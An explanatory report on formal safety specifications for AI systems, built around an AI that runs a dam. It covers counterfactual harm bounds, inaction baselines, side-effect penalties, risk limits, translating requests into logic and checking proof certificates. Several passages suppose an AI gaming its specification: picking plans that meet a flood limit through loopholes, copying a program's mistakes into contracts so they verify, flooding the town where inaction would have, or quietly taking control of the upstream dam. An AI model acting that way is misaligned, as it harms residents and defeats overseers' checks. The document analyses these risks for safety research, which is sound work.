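The AI cuts the probability of a flood from 12 in 10,000 to 2.5 in 10,000, but its plan would still fail the plain limit of 1 in 10,000. The plan passes under the thesis formula, which counts only the 0.5 in 10,000 in the last row.

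Doing nothing always satisfies this formula, because the two histories are then identical and nobody can be harmed in one but not the other. The gatekeeper can therefore approve doing nothing even in a storm where every option would break the plain limit, though that may not be the safest choice.

PCTL cannot express this comparison because its formulas describe one version of a system at a time. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) extends PCTL with an operator for what would have happened under a different policy. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combines temporal and counterfactual operators in another logic, which can be used to check claims about recorded runs of a system. Ammann's 2026 thesis still uses a bound on harm relative to doing nothing as its example specification.

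### Equal death rates, unequal harm

No experiment can measure the probability in the thesis formula directly. Suppose a hospital tests an AI that chooses drug doses, and deaths fall from 2% of patients without the AI to 1% with it. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 would die without the AI and 100 with it. Here are two ways in which this could happen:

| Patients who | If the AI kills nobody | If the AI kills as many as possible |
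|---|---|---|
| die either way | 100 | 0 |
| die only with the AI | 0 | 100 |
| die only without the AI | 100 | 200 |

Both columns fit the results perfectly, since nobody can observe the same patient with and without the AI. The probability that a patient dies because of the AI can therefore be anything from 0 to 1%. In general, if a share p of people die with the AI and a share q without it, the probability lies between

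max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q).

Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that bounds of this kind are the tightest possible, and that even unlimited data can't determine the exact value except in special cases.

This makes the formula much less appealing to anyone who knows only the two rates. When deaths are rare, the upper bound is p, so a cautious gatekeeper has to attribute every death under the AI to the AI, just as they would with the plain limit. To exclude deaths that would have happened anyway, the AI's developers have to show which patients who die under the AI would also have died without it.

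Information about the patients can narrow the range of possible values for the share the AI kills. Suppose 2% of patients have a condition that always kills without the AI and kills half the time with it, and nobody else dies. The overall death rates are still 2% without the AI and 1% with it, but the AI kills nobody. Now suppose half the patients have weak kidneys. None of these die without the AI and 2% die with it, while 4% of the others die without it and none with it. The overall rates are the same, but the AI kills exactly 1% of patients. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that dividing people into two well-chosen groups is enough to reach the tightest upper bound on this share that their recorded traits allow, and the same holds for the lower bound.

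Knowing how a treatment works can also narrow the range of possible harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 20% of patients die, and judging by the death rates alone, either could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. But the first treatment harms nobody, since those who die would have died anyway. The second harms 10%, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it.

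Comparing the effects of different actions is easier for a dam than for a hospital. Engineers can run the same rain through the river equations with two different gate settings and see how the flooding differs at each house.

Where the mechanism is unknown, modellers can add assumptions. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give an example in which a system moves from state 0 to state 1, and ask where it would have gone had it started in state 1. From state 1, the ordinary probabilities are 40% for state 0 and 60% for state 2. Across all the causal models that fit the data, the counterfactual probability of each can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A popular causal model gives 35% and 65%. Lally and colleagues instead assume, among other things, that if an outcome could have happened but didn't, it can't become more likely in the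 imagined case. With their assumptions, the counterfactual probabilities are exactly 40% and 60% again. Their *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to models whose ordinary probabilities are known only within intervals.

Data can't confirm such assumptions, so people have to audit them along with the rest of the world model. Some could easily contain the conclusion to be proved. For instance, assuming that the AI never kills anyone who would have lived without it would reduce the range to zero and make the proof pointless.

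A limit on counterfactual harm can still be practical for narrow tasks. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes software that shortens the list of answers an expert chooses from. The software does harm when the expert would have been right without it but gets the answer wrong with the shorter list. Users set a limit on the average harm, and under certain assumptions existing data are enough to bound that average.

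### Hard cases for the do-nothing baseline

Suppose a storm is about to flood the town and kill 50 people. The AI can divert the water across a farm instead, where it will kill one person who would otherwise have been safe. If the probability of such a storm is 1 in 1,000, a plan that diverts the water exceeds the limit tenfold, while a plan that lets the town flood stays within it. Some people may want this result because they don't trust an AI to decide whom to sacrifice. Richens and colleagues offer a softer rule, which subtracts λ times the expected harm from the expected well-being. With λ = 9, the AI needs to save more than ten lives for each one it takes. But this rule again gives the AI something to maximise instead of a limit to satisfy.

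The predicate Harmed is yes-or-no, so it treats every harm it covers the same. If it covers any injury, someone who would have broken an arm without the AI counts as harmed in the history without the AI. The AI could then kill this person without exceeding the limit. Separate formulas for death, serious injury and minor injury would fix this.

Harm can also occur after the period the formula covers. A plan could keep the town dry for 24 hours by holding back so much water that the dam overflows in the 25th. A condition on the final state would prevent this. For example, the formula could require the reservoir to end the day low enough for the backup to take over safely.

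If the formula covered ten years instead, nearly every plan would fail. Releases of water close roads and shift traffic, so over that time somebody will almost certainly die in a road accident who would have lived if the AI had done nothing. Somebody else will live who would have died, but the formula doesn't subtract lives saved from deaths caused. Richens and colleagues allow harm to be measured only along chosen causal paths, such as the path from the gates through the river to a drowning, but someone then has to decide which paths to leave out.

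People should be slow to leave out persuasion as a path to harm. Suppose the AI writes to the upstream operator and talks them into releasing water. Since the formula compares two histories with the same ω, the result depends on how the model treats the operator's decision. If it is one named choice shared by both histories, the operator does the same thing whether or not the message arrives, so the model can't represent persuasion. If each history has its own choice, the operator could release water only in the history where the AI acts, even if the AI never wrote. The upper probability that the AI causes a flood then includes every flood the operator could cause. It would be more practical to separate the choices only for people the AI can contact, and to prove that it can contact very few.

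One could instead forbid the AI from giving advice it believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests that data on an AI's behaviour can reveal approximately how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. Such an estimate is useful to an investigator, but it is too imprecise for checking a limit of 1 in 10,000.

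The baseline works worst when people have come to rely on the AI. Suppose the AI has run the dam for ten years and the human operators have retired. "Doing nothing" now means that nobody works the gates. If the AI stops work during a storm and the town floods, the formula does not count the flood as harm. The formula would also permit the AI to flood the town deliberately in any storm where an unattended dam would have flooded it.

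*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) identifies the same weakness in agents that compare themselves with inaction. It suggests "following the road" as a better baseline for a car than inaction, but says such baselines are hard to define for every task. For the dam, the baseline could be the retired operators' rulebook. Switching off the AI might then break the limit, so we would lose the guarantee that some option always passes.

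### Two definitions of harm

Philosophers often say that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number by comparing the act with a default action:

harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(act)) ]

U is the person's well-being, and the maximum ensures that gains in some cases don't cancel losses in others. For one person who either lives or dies, with doing nothing as the default, this is the probability in Dalrymple's formula. But for a doctor who neglects a patient, the default would be the standard treatment, while for a passer-by with no duty of care it would be no treatment.

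In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. A waiter is worse off without a tip, but whether the customer harmed him by not tipping depends on whether tips are normal in that country.

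The definitions also give different results when a second danger would have caused the same harm later. Suppose the AI floods a street at noon, and water from an upstream dam would have flooded it at one o'clock. Under Dalrymple's formula, the AI does no harm because it makes no lasting difference compared with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that the upstream water never flooded a dry street. With that fixed, the street would have stayed dry without the AI, so the AI caused the harm. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by ignoring the causal path that runs through the dam.

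Each group has offered counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default is no treatment. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The officer could not have saved him, but the definition by Beckers and colleagues counts the officer's choice as harmful because it lets one hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire.

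The definition by Richens and colleagues suits a gatekeeper better because it gives an expected harm before anyone acts and requires the verifier to compare the plan with only one alternative. The definition by Beckers and colleagues is better suited to deciding, after an accident, what happened. Applying it is computationally intractable in general, though they expect the causal models in such disputes to be small.

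Their default level does handle the town that relies on its AI better. If residents are entitled to dry streets, an AI that abandons the gates harms them. But an AI could then also count as harming anyone below the default whom it could have helped, which would give it a reason to intervene almost everywhere. The do-nothing baseline avoids this risk because it never requires an AI to act.

### Penalties for side effects

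Some researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, have tried to avoid defining harm. One of their methods, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. Washing away a bridge would bring a large penalty because the agent can't rebuild it, while lowering the reservoir by a metre would bring a small one if the next rain refills it.

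Attainable utility preservation, the subject of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, agents using this method still did their main task and avoided side effects that nobody had listed, even when the other goals were chosen at random. The method can also cover a danger that the harm formula misses. An AI that quietly took control of the upstream dam would harm nobody at first, but it would incur a penalty because it would be much better placed to pursue many other goals.

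These methods need a baseline too. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, an agent has a reason to prevent natural changes. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, an agent that has saved the town may have a reason to flood it afterwards to cancel its own effect. Dalrymple's formula doesn't reward this, but it can permit an AI to hold back a flood for two days and then release the water onto the town, because the release harms only people who would have been flooded anyway. The 2018 paper's stepwise baseline would count the release as harm because it compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

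A penalty is still weaker than a limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The method in the 2018 experiments is also hard to scale, because it calculates reachability between every pair of states, and a river model with a million states has a trillion pairs.

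### Where the number comes from

Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 is only an example and has no unit of time, unlike the limits used in the industries that ARIA takes as its models. Certification guidance for large airliners limits each failure that could destroy the aircraft to an average probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They divided the resulting 1 in 10 million per flight hour among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

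US nuclear regulators use a guideline of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. They also want a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident.

The dam's limit is much looser than the similar-looking nuclear guideline because it applies to each plan. If every one-day plan carried the maximum allowed risk, the town would have a 3.6% chance of a flood each year and a more than even chance of one within 20 years. The overall risk also grows with the number of systems. If 10,000 AI systems each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63%.

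The thesis formula also treats one death and a million deaths alike, since it depends only on whether somebody comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a risk curve that gives the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size. In the formula, "there is a person" would become "there are at least N people", with a stricter limit for larger N.

Suppose the curve allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people, and the allowed probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The probability of an event that kills all 8 billion people would then have to stay below about 1 in 800 billion per year. A proof could contain that number, but nobody could justify believing it, because the chance that the world model is missing something is far greater.

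Aviation and nuclear limits rest on conditions that don't hold for harms of unbounded size. An airliner carries a few hundred people, and investigators learn from each crash and correct the rules. Nobody could do that after an accident that killed all of humanity, and there are no past accidents of that kind from which to derive a limit. Numerical limits therefore transfer well to a dam, where engineers can calculate the largest flood the valley could produce. For an AI whose worst outcome has no known size, it makes more sense to limit the size first. For example, people could prove that the controller can send commands only to the gates, and then apply probabilities only to the harm the gates can do.

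## Turning what people say they want into a specification

The people of the town said "do not flood the town", and somebody had to turn that into a formula requiring the probability of a flood to be below 1 in 10,000. No checker can confirm that the formula means what they meant, because a proof relates one formal statement to another, and their sentence is not formal. Writing the sentence more exactly only produces a second formula with the same problem.

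Suppose three engineers each define the word "flood" in P≤0.0001 [ F≤24 flood ]:

- Gauge: the river at the town bridge rises above the 5-metre flood wall.
- Streets: more than 10 centimetres of water stands in some street.
- Difference: more than 10 centimetres of water stands in a street that would have stayed below that depth if the AI had done nothing.

Suppose the AI releases water during heavy rain. The river reaches only 4.8 metres, but that is high enough to stop the storm drains from emptying into it, and 30 centimetres of rainwater collects in the high street. If the AI had left the gates alone, the drains would have carried the rainwater away. In an extreme storm, by contrast, the river would top the wall whatever the AI did.

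| Definition | The release blocks the drains | The river tops the wall regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | no flood | flood |
| Streets | flood | flood |
| Difference | flood | no flood |

Any two of the definitions give different results for at least one of the cases, and a plan could have a valid certificate under any of the three. The residents could probably choose a definition after seeing the two cases, but their original sentence doesn't specify one.

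*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the general problem of automatically translating informal intent into specifications that a computer can check. In one of its examples, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Lahiri considers checking the specification the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether it is right. Requests like this are also incomplete, so Lahiri would let people choose how much precision they need, from a few example inputs and outputs up to a specification so complete that a tool can generate the program from it. A flood limit needs the more precise end of that range, since a handful of example storms can't bound a probability.

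### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The examples apply their ranking to the dam.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI works the gates and nobody has defined a bad outcome |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Hydrologists look at a sample of plans |
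| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model decides whether a plan would "flood the town" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The river stays below the top of the wall |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | The probability of "harm" is below a limit, and a network decides what counts as harm |
| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | An AI drafts definitions of flooding, injury and water shortage, and people check each one |
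| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Engineers and lawyers define every harm a dam can do, including to someone fishing from the bank |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The formula also settles how much a day's water is worth against a wet cellar |

Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write Level 3 specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks where a narrow formula is enough, such as ensuring that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. They also note that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. It is hard to define formally what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but fairly easy to specify that the car must not hit one.

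Level 4 ranks above Level 3 because a learned concept can cover harms that nobody wrote down. But a Level 4 certificate isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because anyone can read the Level 3 formula and see what it leaves out.

### Formulas that contain a neural network

To build a Level 4 specification for the dam, engineers could collect thousands of simulated histories, ask people to label each one harmful or harmless, and train a network N to give any history h a score between 0 and 1. The formula then treats a score of at least 0.5 as harm:

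P( N(h) ≥ 0.5 ) ≤ 0.0001

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so this is a precise statement and a proof of it is possible in principle. But it is a theorem about scores, and it would be just as valid if the people who labelled the histories had misunderstood their instructions. What the town cares about is

P(harm) ≤ P( N(h) ≥ 0.5 ) + P( harm and N(h) < 0.5 ).

The proof bounds the first term on the right. The second term is the probability that the plan causes a harm the network doesn't detect, and the only evidence about this probability comes from tests.

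A network that misses 1% of the harmful histories in a test set may miss far more of the harm that this plan causes, because the plan is not a random sample from the test set. An AI that searches for plans with low scores will find harmful plans that the network scores low as well as harmless ones. If the network missed only 1% of this plan's harm, the probability of harm would be at most 0.0001/0.99, or about 1.01 in 10,000, which is barely above the limit. But if the plan contaminates the drinking water and no training example involved drinking water, the network might miss every case, and the proof would then place no limit on that harm.

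Engineers can limit the damage by adding hand-written rules, so that a history counts as harmful if the network flags it *or* if a street is under more than 10 centimetres of water. Adding a rule can only make the specification stricter, so the certificate guarantees at least the hand-written part. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several specifications at once. A plan might have to pass under five different networks, much as it has to pass under every model of the river. This helps if at least one of the five flags the harm, which is less likely if all five were trained on the same examples.

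### How well language models translate

AI could do much of the work of writing formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. Linear temporal logic has the symbols for "finally", "globally" and "until" but no probabilities. GPT-5.2 did best on a single attempt, with 83% correct, and GPT-5 mini did worst, with 63%. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas) and defining a basic proposition badly (29).

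Another 23 formulas could be true even when the system broke the requirement. One requirement permitted manual override except under two emergency conditions, and the models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer meant "if neither emergency condition holds, override is permitted". This doesn't restrict override during an emergency, although the requirement was meant to do so, but the formula still looks reasonable.

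A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong things. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks did not account for this. When *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required formulas to use the propositions of a given system, GPT-4o, by then an old model, got about 15% right even with worked examples. It mostly chose the wrong propositions or invented new ones.

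For programs, the usual specification is a contract: a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model writes a contract after seeing both the requirement and a program that may be wrong. They used 1,403 short C programs, 903 of them faulty, and switched off the models' extended reasoning. A faithful contract should make verification fail on a faulty program. GPT-5.5's contracts demonstrably did this for 26% of the faulty programs, though the real figure may be higher because the researchers couldn't classify many of the more complicated contracts. Verification wrongly succeeded for 33 faulty programs, and in 27 of those cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the contract.

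The copying matters for a gatekeeper because a contract that follows the program is easier to prove. On correct programs, 37% of GPT-5.5's contracts passed verification when the model received only the code, and 25% passed when it also received the requirement. If developers reward an AI for every certificate that passes, they also reward it for describing what the plan does instead of what the town asked for.

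The newest models do much better on mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (*Beyond Compilation*, 2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, but not that it matches the textbook. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages, produced well-formed statements 87% of the time, but two other checks by language models accepted only 58% as faithful. One mistranslated theorem was about sets of matrices closed under inverses. Lean's main library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the translation, which made the translated theorem false.

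The judge accepted 83% of first attempts from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% from GPT-5.2. The 83% figure is too low, because of the 54 well-formed translations that the judge rejected, a closer review by two AI models classified only four as translation errors. Most of the others were the judge's mistakes, and Lean proved equivalence for nine pairs of statements that the judge had graded differently. *ReForm* (2025) also found errors of meaning in human-written statements, affecting 16% and 39% of those in two well-known collections.

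So models are close to reliable at translating statements that have one clear meaning, as textbook theorems usually do. "Do not flood the town" has several possible meanings, so even a perfect translator would have to choose between the gauge, the streets and the difference.

### Showing people cases

The most direct check is to find a case where candidate specifications disagree and ask people what they want, as in the table of floods at the start of this section. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

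Cases are also easier to judge than formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that both students and researchers misread temporal logic. *STL* (2023) compared two experiments and found that people were better at judging whether a particular history satisfies a formula than whether a specification is right for every possible history. However, the people who judged particular histories already knew temporal logic.

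This check misses mistakes that all the candidates share. If all three engineers forget about the person fishing from the bank, their definitions won't differ on that point, so nobody will ask the residents about it.

### Translating back into words

A model can also translate the formula back into English so that someone can compare it with the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) hides the request from the translating model, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the formula as a sorting requirement. A second model then compares the two English texts. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the back-translation showed that the formula specified removing the last.

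Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. In one part of the test, all 182 faulty contracts had passed formal verification. The method's average success rate across faithful and unfaithful statements was 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both the request and the formal statement. It still accepted about 12% of the unfaithful Lean statements. Its advantage may be temporary, because the gain almost vanished for the strongest judge in a variant where the second model also saw the formal statement.

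*FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can hide an error. If a model translates the gauge formula as "the town does not flood", the two sentences match perfectly, even though the English no longer mentions the gauge. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also turns the English back into a formula and compares the two formulas by machine. A difference shows an error in one of the translations, but agreement is only a necessary condition for correctness, since the same misreading can persist through every translation.

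### Tests and deliberate mistakes

A good specification accepts correct behaviour and rejects incorrect behaviour, and people can test for both before the program exists. Lahiri's method checks that the specification accepts examples of correct outputs, then alters those outputs and checks that the specification rejects them. One specification that experts had rated "strong" was meant for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, so it accepted an empty result even when the lists shared elements.

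One can also test a contract by altering the program. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) inserts small mistakes into programs written in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts and a verifier. If the altered program still passes verification, the contract may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 real programs, examined some of the undetected mistakes by hand and found five weak specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) requires stronger evidence, namely a second program that also satisfies the contract and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Even such a difference doesn't always mean the contract is wrong, because some tasks have more than one right answer.

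At the dam, engineers could delay every gate movement by three hours in the simulator and check whether the formula rejects the altered plan. If the plan floods a street and still passes, the formula needs revising. The number of tests also matters. In a study of 24 older models, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026, *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*) found that automatically generated tests exposed wrong specifications that had passed every hand-written test.

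However, someone has to know which altered outcomes are bad. A simulator can't show that a changed plan would drown someone on the riverbank if it doesn't include the people there.

### Asking more than once

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so when several models translate a sentence independently, their formulas can all be wrong even if a solver proves them equivalent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the last position where a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Out of 30 translations by one model, eight shared an error that allowed −1 for every list and only five were correct, so a vote would have picked the error.

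Their remedy is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages with different building blocks, so that it can't reuse the structure of its first answer. They accept a specification only if the two versions are provably equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% on one benchmark and 43% on a harder one. Disagreement can also show that the request was ambiguous, which for the dam would be at least as useful as agreement.

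Independence is hard to enforce when the translators are AI agents. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes a specification and another has to reconstruct the same rules from the text. The second agent could satisfy the verifier by calling the first agent's definition, so the researchers had to search for such cases and discard them. Even independent translators start from the same sentence, so if the residents forgot to mention drinking water, every version will leave it out.

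None of these checks can find a harm that is missing from the request, the examples and the simulator. Asking people with different experience of the river is more likely to uncover such a harm than doing another round of translation, so there are practical as well as democratic reasons to involve the public.

### Goodhart's law

By Goodhart's law, the gauge at the bridge stops being a good measure of flooding once an AI bases its plans on it. A limit weakens this effect because the AI has no reason to do more than meet it, but the AI's task can still give it a reason to use a loophole.

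Suppose 1,000 plans meet the flood limit, but five of them do so by flooding streets that the gauge doesn't cover. If the AI picks a plan at random, it has a 0.5% chance of picking a harmful one. But if its task is to save as much water as possible, and flooding those streets saves water, it will pick one of the five every time.

Limiting the task as well makes harm much less likely. Suppose 200 of the plans, including the five harmful ones, save at least ten days' supply. If the AI picks one of those 200 at random, the chance of harm falls from certainty to 2.5%, which is still far too high for a town.

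A limit on floods also helps only if plans can easily meet it without using a loophole. Suppose the limit is so strict that, out of a million plans, only 20 meet it by actually preventing floods, while 30 meet it through a loophole. Then 60% of the plans that pass are harmful, even if the AI picks among them at random. Dalrymple and colleagues require only that it be conceivable to satisfy the specification completely, which isn't enough to prevent this. A stricter limit can therefore make the town less safe if the definition of "flood" has loopholes.

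So limits weaken the effect of Goodhart's law when the task is also limited and there are many safe plans. They do nothing against an AI that aims to cause the harm, because it has a reason to look for loopholes even when thousands of safe plans would pass.

### Whose limit?

We can try to infer what people want from what they do, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't identify a person's goals uniquely. Suppose the dam's old operators always lowered the reservoir before a storm. They may have wanted to protect the town or the dam, and we can't tell which from their records unless the two aims conflicted at some point.

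Anyone who asks people directly must decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three groups of equal size each name the highest yearly flood risk they would accept. People by the river say 1 in 100,000, people in the town centre say 1 in 10,000, and farmers who need the water say 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,700. If the farmers exaggerate and say 1 in 100, the average rises to about 1 in 300. The median is 1 in 10,000 either way, so the farmers would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

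But the median can be unfair to the people most at risk. If slightly more than half the town lives uphill, the median limit will suit people whose houses can't flood. Using the strictest answer would protect people by the river, but it would also let one person who demands zero risk block every plan.

Choosing the definition of "flood" is harder still, because the options don't lie on a scale. Suppose the groups rank the three definitions like this:

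| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | streets | difference | gauge |
| Town centre | difference | gauge | streets |
| Farmers | gauge | streets | difference |

Two of the three groups prefer the streets definition to the difference definition, two prefer difference to gauge, and two prefer gauge to streets. Whichever definition the town adopts, a majority would prefer another. This is Condorcet's paradox. The definition adopted then depends on the voting procedure, which also has to be chosen.

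ARIA has funded six teams to work on the social side of its programme, and two of their projects address these problems directly. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one on combining safety preferences through social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads the other, on specifications that people reach by deliberating together. A third project, led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, aims to develop better formal models of society. ARIA's list of the projects describes their aims but doesn't include any results.

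In the 2026 thesis, Ammann asks for procedures that still work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known, and for bargaining solutions as well as votes. Bargaining suits the dam because the groups can trade. The farmers could pay for a higher flood wall in return for more water in the reservoir, and the riverside group might then accept a plan it would have voted against. Ammann wants a specification to be close to what the people it affects would endorse on reflection. No certificate can show that a formula meets this standard, so the town needs a way to reconsider the formula after the gatekeeper has started using it.

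## Proving a bound for every model in the set

Once the town has chosen a formula, someone has to prove that a plan meets it under every model of the river. Checking the models one at a time won't work, because even one unknown probability between 0.01 and 0.03 gives infinitely many of them. A small model of the reservoir shows how a few sums can cover them all.

### The reservoir in numbers

Suppose the AI's plan is fixed, and the reservoir is always normal, strained or flooded. One step lasts eight hours, so a one-day plan has three steps. In each step:

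- A normal reservoir becomes strained with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and otherwise stays normal.
- A strained reservoir floods the town with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and otherwise returns to normal.

The probabilities can change from step to step within these intervals. The limit in this example is a 0.0005 chance of a flood during the day, starting from normal.

Backward recursion starts at the end of the day and works towards the beginning. Write V_k for the upper probability of a flood within the next k steps. It is always 1 for a flooded reservoir, and with no steps left it is 0 for the other two conditions. Each further step takes the worst average of the values already found:

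V_{k+1}(normal) = max over a of [ a · V_k(strained) + (1 − a) · V_k(normal) ]

V_{k+1}(strained) = max over b of [ b · 1 + (1 − b) · V_k(normal) ]

A strained state is never better than a normal one, and a flood is worse than either, so the maximum always occurs when a and b take their largest values, 0.03 and 0.01.

| Steps left | From normal | From strained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
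| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000591 | 0.010297 |

The figure that matters is 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.0003 = 0.000591. It is over the limit, so the plan fails.

Someone who replaced each interval with its midpoint (0.02 and 0.0055) would get about 0.000218 from the same recursion, well below the limit, and approve the plan. If hydrologists can show that the chance of becoming strained is at most 0.02, however, the worst case is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0002 = 0.000396, which proves that the plan meets the limit for every model in the set.

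The recursion also shows which evidence is worth collecting. The worst case doesn't depend on the lower ends of the intervals, so raising them would not change the bound. Lowering either upper end would improve the bound, but that requires new data or a safer plan. A failed proof is not evidence about the river, so it doesn't justify narrowing an interval.

### The table is a certificate

For the narrower interval, the AI could send the gatekeeper this table:

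| Steps left | From normal | From strained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | not needed |

The checker doesn't have to find the worst case or trust whoever found it. It only has to confirm that each entry is at least the average of the entries one step later, whatever the probabilities. The average changes in a straight line as a probability changes, so checking both ends of an interval covers everything in between. At the upper ends, the inequalities are:

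0 ≥ 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0

0.01 ≥ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 (for one step left, and again for two)

0.0002 ≥ 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0

0.0004 ≥ 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0002

The lower ends give five more, and the last check is that 0.0004 is within the limit. Entries can be rounded up, as the 0.0004 was, because a higher entry only loosens the bound. If someone lowered the 0.0002 to 0.0001 to make the plan look safer, the third line would fail and the checker would reject the table.

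A certifying algorithm returns a proof along with its answer. This is useful because programs that verify probabilistic systems can themselves contain bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding errors or faulty components from other suppliers, as *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper's certificates are tables like the one above, with one number per state, but they cover unlimited time. An upper bound is valid if no state's number is below the average of its successors' numbers. A certificate for a lower bound must also show that the target can be reached, because a state that leads only back to itself would pass the corresponding check with any number. Proving a limit on harm requires only the upper bound.

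Chatterjee and colleagues wrote their certificates for models with exact probabilities, but the upper bounds also work for intervals once the plan is fixed. The problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which an opponent picks a corner of the set of possible probabilities in each state.

They proved their checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and certified 396 of 447 benchmark results. With exact arithmetic, producing a certificate typically took at most twice as long as computing the answer alone. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with a million. Above 10 million states, the search for a certificate usually ran out of time. A standard method with ordinary computer arithmetic produced many invalid certificates, so the worry about rounding was justified. They have not verified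 the step that turns a readable model into a list of states and probabilities, so an error there would go unnoticed.

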